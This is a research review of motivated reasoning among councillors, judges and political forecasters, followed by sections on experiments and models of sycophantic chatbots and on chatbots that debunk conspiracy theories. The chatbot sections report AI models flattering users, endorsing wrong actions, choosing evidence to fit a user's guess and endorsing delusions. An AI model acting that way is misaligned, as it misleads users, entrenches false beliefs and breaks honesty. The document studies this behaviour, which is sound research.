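The experiments on time are also weak evidence about the effects of exceptional amounts of thought. They mostly made people think less than usual and compared them with people who gave a survey question ordinary attention, which in Sweden meant about a minute. Even doubling that time is very different from spending years on a question.

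Over years, people choose what to read and whom to talk to, and each conclusion they reach becomes a prior belief for the next. Bago and colleagues hope that good information would gradually improve these prior beliefs, so that people later reason from better ones. But a person who rejects each new argument because it conflicts with a belief, and then counts the rejection as further support for that belief, will grow more certain without learning anything. A fifteen-minute experiment cannot show which of these outcomes is more common.

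## Politicians, judges and political forecasters

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public, whose answers affected nobody. Kahan's argument that motivated reasoning is rational depends on this lack of consequences. The decisions of politicians and judges affect other people, and governments and firms consult political experts before acting. All three groups also know more about politics or law than most people. They should be less biased than the public if high stakes make people careful, but more biased if knowledge mainly helps people defend their side.

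### Danish councillors and performance figures

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey in late 2014, and 954 did. Danish councils run schools and elderly care and regularly decide whether to hand services to private firms, an issue that has long divided the parties. The survey first asked councillors whether they preferred public or private suppliers. Two years later, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,006 members of the public.

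Councillors then read a table showing how many people were satisfied or dissatisfied with two schools, or with two suppliers of road maintenance. As with the gun-control table, they had to compare proportions to find that one had satisfied 84% of people and the other 75%. Some tables labelled the two public and private, and others labelled them A and B.

With the neutral labels, 73–77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private suppliers made no difference. With the political labels, estimated accuracy was 84–98% among councillors who most welcomed the correct answer and 38–61% among those who most disliked it. Members of the public showed a similar bias about schools but no clear bias about roads. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly, so experience of government had not protected the councillors from bias or made them noticeably worse.

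Some of this bias may come from ordinary prior beliefs. A councillor who has dealt with unreliable contractors for ten years might answer from that experience, even though the question was only about what the table showed. Baekgaard and colleagues think motivated reasoning is more likely, but they cannot rule out this explanation.

They also tested whether more evidence would help, expecting five consistent results to be harder to resist than one. Councillors read one, three or five comparisons of a public and a private supplier's success in rehabilitating people after injuries, each covering a different injury. Every comparison favoured the same supplier, by about 83% to 75%.

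Instead, the bias seemed to grow as councillors saw more evidence. When the private supplier was better, the gap in accuracy between the councillors who most liked that answer and those who most disliked it was 28 percentage points with one comparison and 50 with five. The gap grew by about as much when the public supplier was better, but chance could explain that result. Most of the growth came from councillors who welcomed the answer, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 92%. The extra evidence didn't help those who disliked the answer, but it didn't clearly make them less accurate either, so this is not good evidence that unwelcome facts backfire.

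One possible reason is that five comparisons take more work than one, and people who give up on the arithmetic choose the answer they expect. If so, the cause was the amount of arithmetic rather than a stronger wish to be right about private firms. The experiment did not include a version with the percentages already worked out, a change that reduced bias when Gustafsson and colleagues tried it with the British public.

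### Having to justify an answer

Politicians constantly have to justify their decisions, which should make them more careful if they respond like the people in Kunda's review. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2024) tested this with 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Participants read a table about two suppliers of care for the elderly. The researchers warned some of them beforehand that they would have to write a short argument for their answer, suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better.

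The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people who most disliked and most liked the correct answer.

| | Most unwelcome | Most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

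Having to justify their answers made councillors significantly more biased. It seemed to make the public less biased, though that result was weaker (p = 0.09). Without the requirement, councillors were more accurate than the public whether or not they liked the answer, and if anything less biased.

The councillors had probably not become careless. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors clicked on boxes to reveal figures about two schools. Those who expected to justify their judgement spent 29.3 seconds reading the figures, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. If such councillors also worked harder on the table about care, their extra effort accompanied more bias, as Kahan would expect of able partisans. But the researchers measured effort and bias in different tasks, two years apart, so they did not observe the same people both working harder and showing more bias.

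Politicians' greater interest in politics does not seem to explain the difference, because among the public the requirement reduced bias most in people who were very interested in politics. Time in office may matter more, since the requirement increased bias among councillors who had served for at least five years but had no clear effect on those first elected a year earlier. Experienced councillors also changed their arguments to suit the result. They cited the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often turned to other considerations, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not.

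Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job that voters punish inconsistency, and so treat a request for reasons as a request to defend their position. This is plausible, but they did not design their study to test it. Only 39% of the councillors were newcomers, so an effect would have been harder to detect among them. Stubborn councillors may also be more likely to win re-election.

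The wording of the task may also have contributed, because it asked participants what they would emphasize to persuade an opponent that they were right. Politicians might respond differently if they had to satisfy someone who cared only about accuracy. Christensen and Moynihan cite an American experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, who sent state legislators letters warning that false statements could harm their reputations and chances of re-election. Those legislators were less likely to receive a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards. They may only have become more careful about what they said, but the letters at least pushed them towards accuracy.

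The two Danish papers drew on the same 2,445 councillors in late 2014, and apparently on the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### Officials in other countries

Evidence from elsewhere is thinner and mostly concerns related questions. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) studied "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, such as by changing the default option. Both American adults and practising policymakers thought nudges in general were more ethical when the example they read suited their politics. Christensen and Moynihan also cite research finding that serving politicians in Belgium, Israel and Canada were at least as prone as the public to several common errors of judgement, though these errors were not specifically political.

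Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) describes research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, and that correcting this mistake did not change their opinions. This isn't necessarily motivated reasoning, since their opinions may never have depended on the number.

Christensen and Moynihan report that discussion with colleagues reduced confirmation bias in an experiment with policy experts at international organizations, a more hopeful result for officials who do not face voters.

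### Judges and lawyers

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked them to imagine they were deciding the case. In one problem, a law banned leaving junk or debris in a wildlife reserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing illegally. The other half read that they were builders working on a border fence who meant to drink the water themselves. The defendants' identity should not affect whether a refillable container counts as debris.

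In the other problem, a police officer had passed confidential information to a family-planning centre. The law punished officials who "knowingly" broke the rule against this, and the officer said he had not known that the rule existed. Participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence. Some read that the centre offered abortion advice, and others read that it counselled women against abortion.

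The public's decisions depended heavily on who was involved. Among hierarchical individualists, who accept social rank and dislike government interference, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the builders. The next table combines the two problems and shows how much more likely people were to find that someone had broken the law when that verdict suited their outlook.

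| | Effect of outlook | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 points | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 points | ±12 |

The judges' results were about 20 times as likely if the judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points. They were only about three times as likely with no bias as with a bias of 5 points, so a small bias remains possible. The students' results are too imprecise to show whether the students resembled the lawyers or the public.

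The judges in this experiment did not favour their own side, even though they should be good at rationalizing if reflective people generally are. Kahan and colleagues note that an earlier sample of state judges solved an average of 1.23 of the three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with about 0.65 for the general population.

The proposed reason is professional judgement. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn used the term "situation sense" for a lawyer's trained ability to see what kind of case is at hand. Kahan and colleagues combine this idea with Howard Margolis's argument that experts in many fields rely on recognizing patterns. Strong chess players rely more on recognizing promising positions, which they learn to do over thousands of hours of play, than on calculating more moves ahead. Doctors have to recognize which diseases are plausible before they know what tests to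 order. Experts still need careful reasoning to review their successes and failures, which gradually improves their ability to recognize patterns.

On this account, a judge reading about the water containers sees a familiar question about how broadly to interpret the word "debris", and gives little attention to the politics of the border because it is not part of that question. Legal training would then reduce bias by changing what people focus on rather than by making them think harder. The councillors who had to justify their answers probably did think harder, but without a shared professional habit of identifying which facts mattered.

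The judges and lawyers were still politically divided over climate change and legalizing marijuana, much as the public was. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people only within their own field. That seems likely, but the study tested this claim less well than it tested legal reasoning, because it asked participants how serious they thought these risks were without giving them evidence to weigh. As with the surveys of science literacy, the disagreement could come from different prior beliefs and exposure to different news.

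The protection may depend on the question, even within law. Both problems had an answer that most trained readers preferred. In the police case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers in the most opposed cultural groups thought the officer had broken the law. An older experiment by Redding and Reppucci asked judges about research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The judges' politics predicted whether they would treat the research as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they would admit it as evidence.

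Kahan and colleagues reply that a constitutional question of this kind properly involves moral judgement, so disagreement over it is not bias. They may be right, but legal training seems to produce agreement mainly where the law supplies a standard, and many government decisions have no such standard. The judges were also volunteers deciding hypothetical cases, so they risked neither public anger nor their chances of promotion.

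### Experts who predict politics

Political experts often know their subject as well as judges know the law, but it is harder to tell whether they are right. In a study that ran for about two decades, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2017; first published in 2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate the chances of future events, then compared their estimates with what happened. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the total at about 28,000 predictions. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, probably because experts gave a separate probability for each possible outcome, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same.

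The experts were barely more accurate than random guessing and barely, if at all, better than well-informed non-experts. How they thought made a significant difference to their accuracy, but education, years of experience, access to classified information and left–right ideology did not. Tetlock borrowed an old image to distinguish "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea and are confident in it, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and sources and are more willing to say "maybe".

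Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives foxes' and hedgehogs' scores on a measure of accuracy that sets the average expert at zero. Foxes scored 0.015, far below the best statistical models at 0.07. Hedgehogs scored −0.025, which was worse than random guessing at −0.01. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007).

*Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes were more accurate within their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs were less accurate. Averaged together, experts were no more accurate within their field than outside it. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did far worse than moderate hedgehogs, but extremism made little difference among foxes.

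This is some of the best evidence in the field that knowledge can harm judgement, and it concerns people with strong general theories of politics. A specialist with one big idea presumably has more facts to fit into it and more confidence that they fit. But the errors may not have come from reasoning towards a desired conclusion, since a hedgehog could sincerely believe a bad theory and apply it most boldly where he knows most. Dividing 284 people by style, extremism and field also leaves small groups, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

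The experts' reactions to being wrong look more like motivated reasoning. Hedgehogs tended to say that the event they had predicted had almost happened or had not happened yet. Foxes changed their minds more readily and came closer to revising their beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires. Some forecasts do come true late, so a single excuse is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, but someone who habitually made such excuses could hold on to a theory after almost any result.

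Tetlock also tried to make experts more open-minded by having them consider several possible futures before forecasting. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, because they gave too much weight to unlikely events.

### Training, feedback and the cost of changing one's mind

In the legal experiment, lawyers did about as well as judges, although many lawyers are paid to argue for one side. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on judges' duty to be neutral, or on American judges often having more secure jobs than politicians. Judges and lawyers are both trained to recognize a good legal answer, including one they would rather not reach. Councillors have no equivalent training in comparing suppliers of elderly care, and political experts with rival theories often disagree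 about what would count as a good answer.

Feedback is another difference. Gardner and Tetlock point to weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. These forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. Political predictions are often vague and may take years to test, and by then the people who made them can usually blame an unforeseen event for any error. A councillor who misjudges a private supplier may never learn how the public one would have performed.

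Some people also lose more than others by changing their minds. Voters may call a politician who changes position a flip-flopper. Tetlock argues that television favours confident hedgehogs, and the better-known experts in his study were slightly less accurate. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, found that clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes, so a hedgehog who moved towards the consensus would no longer have been useful to them. Judges have closer to the opposite incentive, because open partisanship damages their reputations.

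Accountability could therefore reduce or increase bias, depending on what the audience rewards. The Danish councillors had to face an imagined opponent and became more partisan, while the American legislators faced fact-checkers and made fewer false statements. This reading is reasonable, but only those two experiments randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability. The differences between professions could also arise because different people choose to become judges, politicians and pundits.

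Gardner and Tetlock propose a way to make political judgement more like weather forecasting. Before a policy begins, each side would state what it expects to happen and what result would make it admit it was wrong. This would give politicians clearer feedback and make it harder to invent an excuse afterwards. But it would need an arbiter whom committed people on both sides trusted, which is difficult to arrange if one side appoints the arbiter.

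## Chatbots that agree with their users

The Danish councillors who had to justify their answers were writing for an imagined opponent, whereas people who ask a chatbot are more likely to find agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all of which readers had agreed showed the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

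Chatbots can mirror a user's political views even if the user never states them. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it. A third version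 had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and lowered certainty. These changes are small, but they come from one brief conversation, and the experiment cannot show whether the effects would accumulate over many conversations.

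The unmodified chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, which surprised the researchers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which a standard chatbot made people's choices less polarized. It also stresses Rathje and colleagues' null result and adds that even their specially instructed chatbots only sometimes shifted attitudes. So Rathje and colleagues showed that a chatbot can entrench political views if someone sets it up to agree, but not that ordinary chatbots do so.

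The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and three companies' models, tested which part of sycophancy is responsible for its effects. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up more extreme after talking to the agreeable one than after talking to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts change attitudes, while validation makes the conversation enjoyable. Because the experiment compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones, part of the difference may come from opposing facts making people more moderate.

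*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment from August 2026, also found that slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes and that tone had a smaller one. It tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a policy many people know little about, and varied whether the information favoured or opposed the policy and whether the tone was neutral or sycophantic. Opinions on a little-known policy are presumably easier to move than opinions on abortion, so the effect may be smaller on issues like that.

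People were poor at noticing a chatbot's slant when they agreed with it. Rathje's participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred to talk to the agreeable ones. Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that people changed their opinions most often with a chatbot that opposed them (59%, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one), but trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less.

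### Conflicts in people's own lives

Cheng and colleagues studied people's judgments of whether they were in the right in a quarrel, a question on which almost everyone has a directional goal. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of what users had done.

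Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, a 25% difference. They were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point difference combines any effect of approval with any effect of disapproval. A neutral version would have been hard to make because users often took neutral replies as tacit approval. The results show that the two kinds of chatbot led to different levels of conviction, but they don't show how much the agreeable one increased conviction compared with no advice.

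The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

In a related experiment, 801 people imagined being in such a conflict and read advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

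### How agreement can pass for evidence

Mistaking a flatterer for an objective source can mislead even someone who doesn't care what the answer is. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a hypothetical user who updates beliefs using Bayes' theorem.

The user has some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She chooses one as her working hypothesis, h*, and is more likely to choose a hypothesis the more strongly she believes it. She tells the chatbot her choice, and the chatbot gives her a new example, d₁. She then revises her beliefs:

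p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here p(d₁ | h) is the probability of the new example if h is true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so she rescales the results to add up to 100%.

A user is right to treat each of a chatbot's examples as independent evidence if the chatbot draws them from the world. As examples accumulate, they will favour the hypothesis that best describes the world. But a sycophantic chatbot draws them from p(d | h*), the distribution she would expect if her working hypothesis, h*, were true. If she still treats each one as independent evidence, she is checking her guess against examples that the chatbot produced from it.

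Suppose a policy does not work, but a user thinks it has a 60% chance of working. Three quarters of reports on a working policy are favourable, compared with one quarter of reports on a failing one. A favourable report therefore multiplies her odds that the policy works by three, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. If she tells a sycophantic chatbot that the policy works, it will typically give her three favourable reports in every four. The table shows her belief that the policy works after a typical run of reports.

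| Reports read | Chatbot fits reports to "it works" | Chatbot fits reports to "it fails" | Chatbot draws reports from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 93% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 99% | 2% | 2% |

A user who guesses that the policy fails is right only by luck, because the chatbot would have made her just as sure of her guess if the policy had worked.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users who all start at 60%, 60 tell the chatbot that the policy works, and 45 of them get a favourable first report. The other 40 say that it fails, and 10 of them get a favourable report. In total, 55 users rise to 82% and 45 fall to 33%, so the average is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, users' average belief in each hypothesis is the same after consulting the chatbot as before.

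Individual users, however, keep moving apart. Eventually about 60 are nearly certain that the policy works and about 40 are nearly certain that it doesn't. A survey would find extreme polarization, even though the users began with identical beliefs and gave every report the same weight. They were mistaken only about where the reports came from. Taber and Lodge's students also read lopsided evidence, but they had picked it themselves from labelled sources and could have allowed for their own selection.

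### Guessing a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 online participants with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another set.

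The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sets. If a participant guessed "rising by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one instructed to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Both sets obey the true rule. Another chatbot used a fixed list of random even numbers regardless of the guess, and an unmodified one had no instructions about which sets to choose.

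| How the chatbot chose the sets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random sets as with the unmodified chatbot. A fifth version had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about the sets. With that version, 11.8% of participants found the rule, only slightly more than with the unmodified one.

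The unmodified chatbot raised confidence by only about five points. It did more harm by not raising the doubts that random sets raised. Most of those doubts were justified, because most people's guesses were wrong. The exact size of the fall in confidence with random sets is uncertain, because 16% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sets fitted their guesses.

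The chatbot that contradicted people's guesses was not significantly better at leading them to the rule than the one that confirmed them (p = 0.14), and random sets of numbers did about twice as well. A likely reason is that 2-8-14 disproves "rising by two" but still fits "rising in equal steps", while a random set such as 12-4-8 would rule out both. An adviser that always argues back is therefore a poor substitute for an impartial one, because it still chooses its evidence with the person's belief in mind.

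In the puzzle, participants' only information about the rule came from the chatbot. People discussing a political issue such as gun control have years of other evidence, which may be one reason why the unmodified GPT-4o had no clear effect on Rathje's participants. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker for deeply held beliefs, because these are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

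### An ideal reasoner who becomes certain of a falsehood

Some chatbot users have reportedly become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations. These reports led Chandra and colleagues (2026) to ask, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, whether such users must be reasoning badly. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly. The user starts with a 50% belief in a claim that is true. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, the chatbot obtains two pieces of data about the claim and replies, and she updates her belief.

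An impartial chatbot passes on one of the two pieces at random. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot chooses a piece to support the opinion the user has just stated. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies and counted how often the user became 99% sure that the claim was false.

When the user assumed that the chatbot was impartial, the user was more likely to become certain of a falsehood the more sycophantic the chatbot was. This risk was greatest when the chatbot could invent data. Restricting it to true data reduced this risk, but the user was significantly more likely to become certain of the falsehood even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

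True data can have this effect when a chatbot selects which data to share. Suppose that 60% of studies support a true claim and 40% contradict it, and that these proportions would be reversed for a false claim. Suppose also that the chatbot has two studies of a true claim and shows the user one. An impartial chatbot would show a contradicting study 40% of the time. If the user has just called the claim false, a sycophantic chatbot will show her a contradicting study whenever it has one. Both studies support the claim only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so she sees a contradicting study the other 64% of the time. That is close to the 60% she would expect from an impartial source if the claim were false.

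The simulated user starts with no opinion, so chance strongly influences her early on. If the first few pieces of data happen to be misleading, she begins to state the false opinion more often, and the chatbot then finds support for it. This could not happen if she kept her opinions to herself, because the chatbot would have nothing to agree with.

The model also assumes that she has no other source of information, which is probably the assumption that matters most for real life. Someone who also read a newspaper or talked to a sceptical friend would receive evidence that did not depend on her opinion. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that includes such sources. Once sycophantic feedback passes a critical threshold in this model, a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. Genuine outside information can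 dislodge the opinion.

Chat logs give some evidence of a spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses conversations in which users expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But the better fit does not prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs, and because the logs were selected for delusions, they cannot show how common such spirals are.

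### Whether it helps to know that the chatbot flatters

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often it is. The user estimates this rate from the chatbot's replies while learning about the claim. False certainty still occurred, but it became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, so warning users is worthwhile.

When a chatbot could invent data, the risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. The risk declined when 60% or more were sycophantic, because users can easily detect flattery that frequent. When the chatbot could report only true data, the risk was significantly higher whenever at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic. Selected truths misled informed users more easily than invented data did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

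If the informed user in the two-study example knew that the chatbot always agreed with her when it could, she would expect to see a contradicting study 64% of the time if the claim were true and 84% of the time if it were false. Seeing one would then multiply her odds that the claim is false by only 1.3, instead of the 1.5 that an impartial source would justify. A supporting study would count for more than usual, multiplying her odds that the claim is true by 2.25, because the chatbot shows her one only when neither study contradicts the claim. She would eventually reach the truth by interpreting the evidence this way, but she would need to know how the chatbot selects it, and she would not learn that from a general warning about flattery.

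Bayes' theorem limits the danger. If the informed user's assumptions about how the chatbot works are right, she will be wrong no more than about one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase in risk can be small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

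When the chatbot was very sycophantic and free to invent data, the informed user learned to distrust it and stayed near 50%. She avoided a false belief but knew no more about the truth than when she began.

Real people will probably protect themselves less well than the simulated user, who starts out suspicious and keeps track of every reply. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who has been warned about flattery may still think her own chatbot agrees with her because she is right.

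### Entrenchment without motivated reasoning

The user in both models has no preferred conclusion. She belongs to no party, would lose nothing by changing her mind, and gives each piece of evidence the weight it would deserve if it came from an impartial source. Her beliefs still become more extreme, and she becomes more certain of them. An observer who saw only the result could easily mistake it for motivated reasoning.

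In the models, greater ability could also deepen entrenchment without increasing bias. In the policy example, someone who cannot interpret the reports stays at 60% however many the chatbot supplies, while someone who reads each one correctly reaches 99% after eight. Greater numeracy would therefore make a person easier to mislead, unless it also made her better at noticing how the chatbot had selected the reports. None of these experiments tested whether numeracy helps people notice this. In the large replication of the gun-control experiment, numeracy did not amplify bias, but that result does not address selective evidence, because every participant received a complete table and only had to read it.

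The remedies differ too. Paying this user to be accurate or giving her more time to think would not help, since she already wants the truth and makes no errors of inference. She needs evidence gathered without regard to her opinion.

Motivation can influence which adviser people choose. Rathje's participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference gives developers little reason to make their models less sycophantic. A person might choose a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to, reason faultlessly from everything it tells them, and still reach the same conclusions as a motivated reasoner.

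Flattery of this kind is much older than chatbots. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to "yes-men" who constantly validate their superiors. People often cite yes-men to explain why the very powerful can seem detached from reality. If the extension works, a leader could become certain of a falsehood despite weighing every report fairly, because subordinates chose which reports to pass on.

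## Chatbots that moderate or correct their users

A chatbot that favours its user's opinion can still make the user more moderate, because a reply that mostly agrees may also mention something the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this happens with ordinary chatbots across a wide range of decisions. Other researchers have instructed chatbots to argue against their users on beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could barely change.

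### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. For instance, participants chose how to invest money, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Some tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had correct answers. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier project by other economists, so they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result.

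Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then either went straight to the decision or first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The ordinary chatbot was instructed to be friendly and concise. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each participant experienced all three conditions over ten tasks.

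The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices varied.

| Advice before the decision | Share of the chatbot's points that favoured the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
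| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it closed about a fifth of the gap. Extra sycophancy removed most of this effect but did not leave people further apart than no advice did (p = 0.34). The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only ten of these reductions were at least marginally significant on their own. The clearest sign of widening was in a task about how much people would pay for coffee (p = 0.054).

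Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, in fields including economics, psychology and computer science, what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks. About 82% predicted it would push the two sides apart, and only 10% expected it to bring them together as much as it did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think useful information outweighed the flattery. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked reasons on the other side, so one opposing point may change the decision more than several supporting points they had already considered. In tasks with correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Two other explanations fit the results less well. The more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated people more than the ordinary one if they had recoiled from the flattery, and about as much if they had only benefited from a few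 more minutes of thought.

The evidence that advice improved judgement is weaker for tasks without a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people doing these tasks became more certain they had made the best choice for themselves. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one did, while apparently improving accuracy less. An adviser can therefore make people surer of a decision without making it better or more extreme.

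The ordinary chatbot's flattery was typical of commercial products. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models, and all of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Rathje's participants had preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, so people may like some agreement but not want more and more of it.

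### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories as motivated reasoning. On this view, people hold such beliefs because they want certainty, control or a place in a group, so contrary evidence should have little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that most believers had never seen good evidence against their particular reasons.

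Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which could see their reasons and had instructions to persuade them that the theory was false. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

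In one experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group, and in another it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, average belief had not significantly recovered. The dialogues also worked on political theories, reducing belief in fraud at the 2020 presidential election by about 11 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

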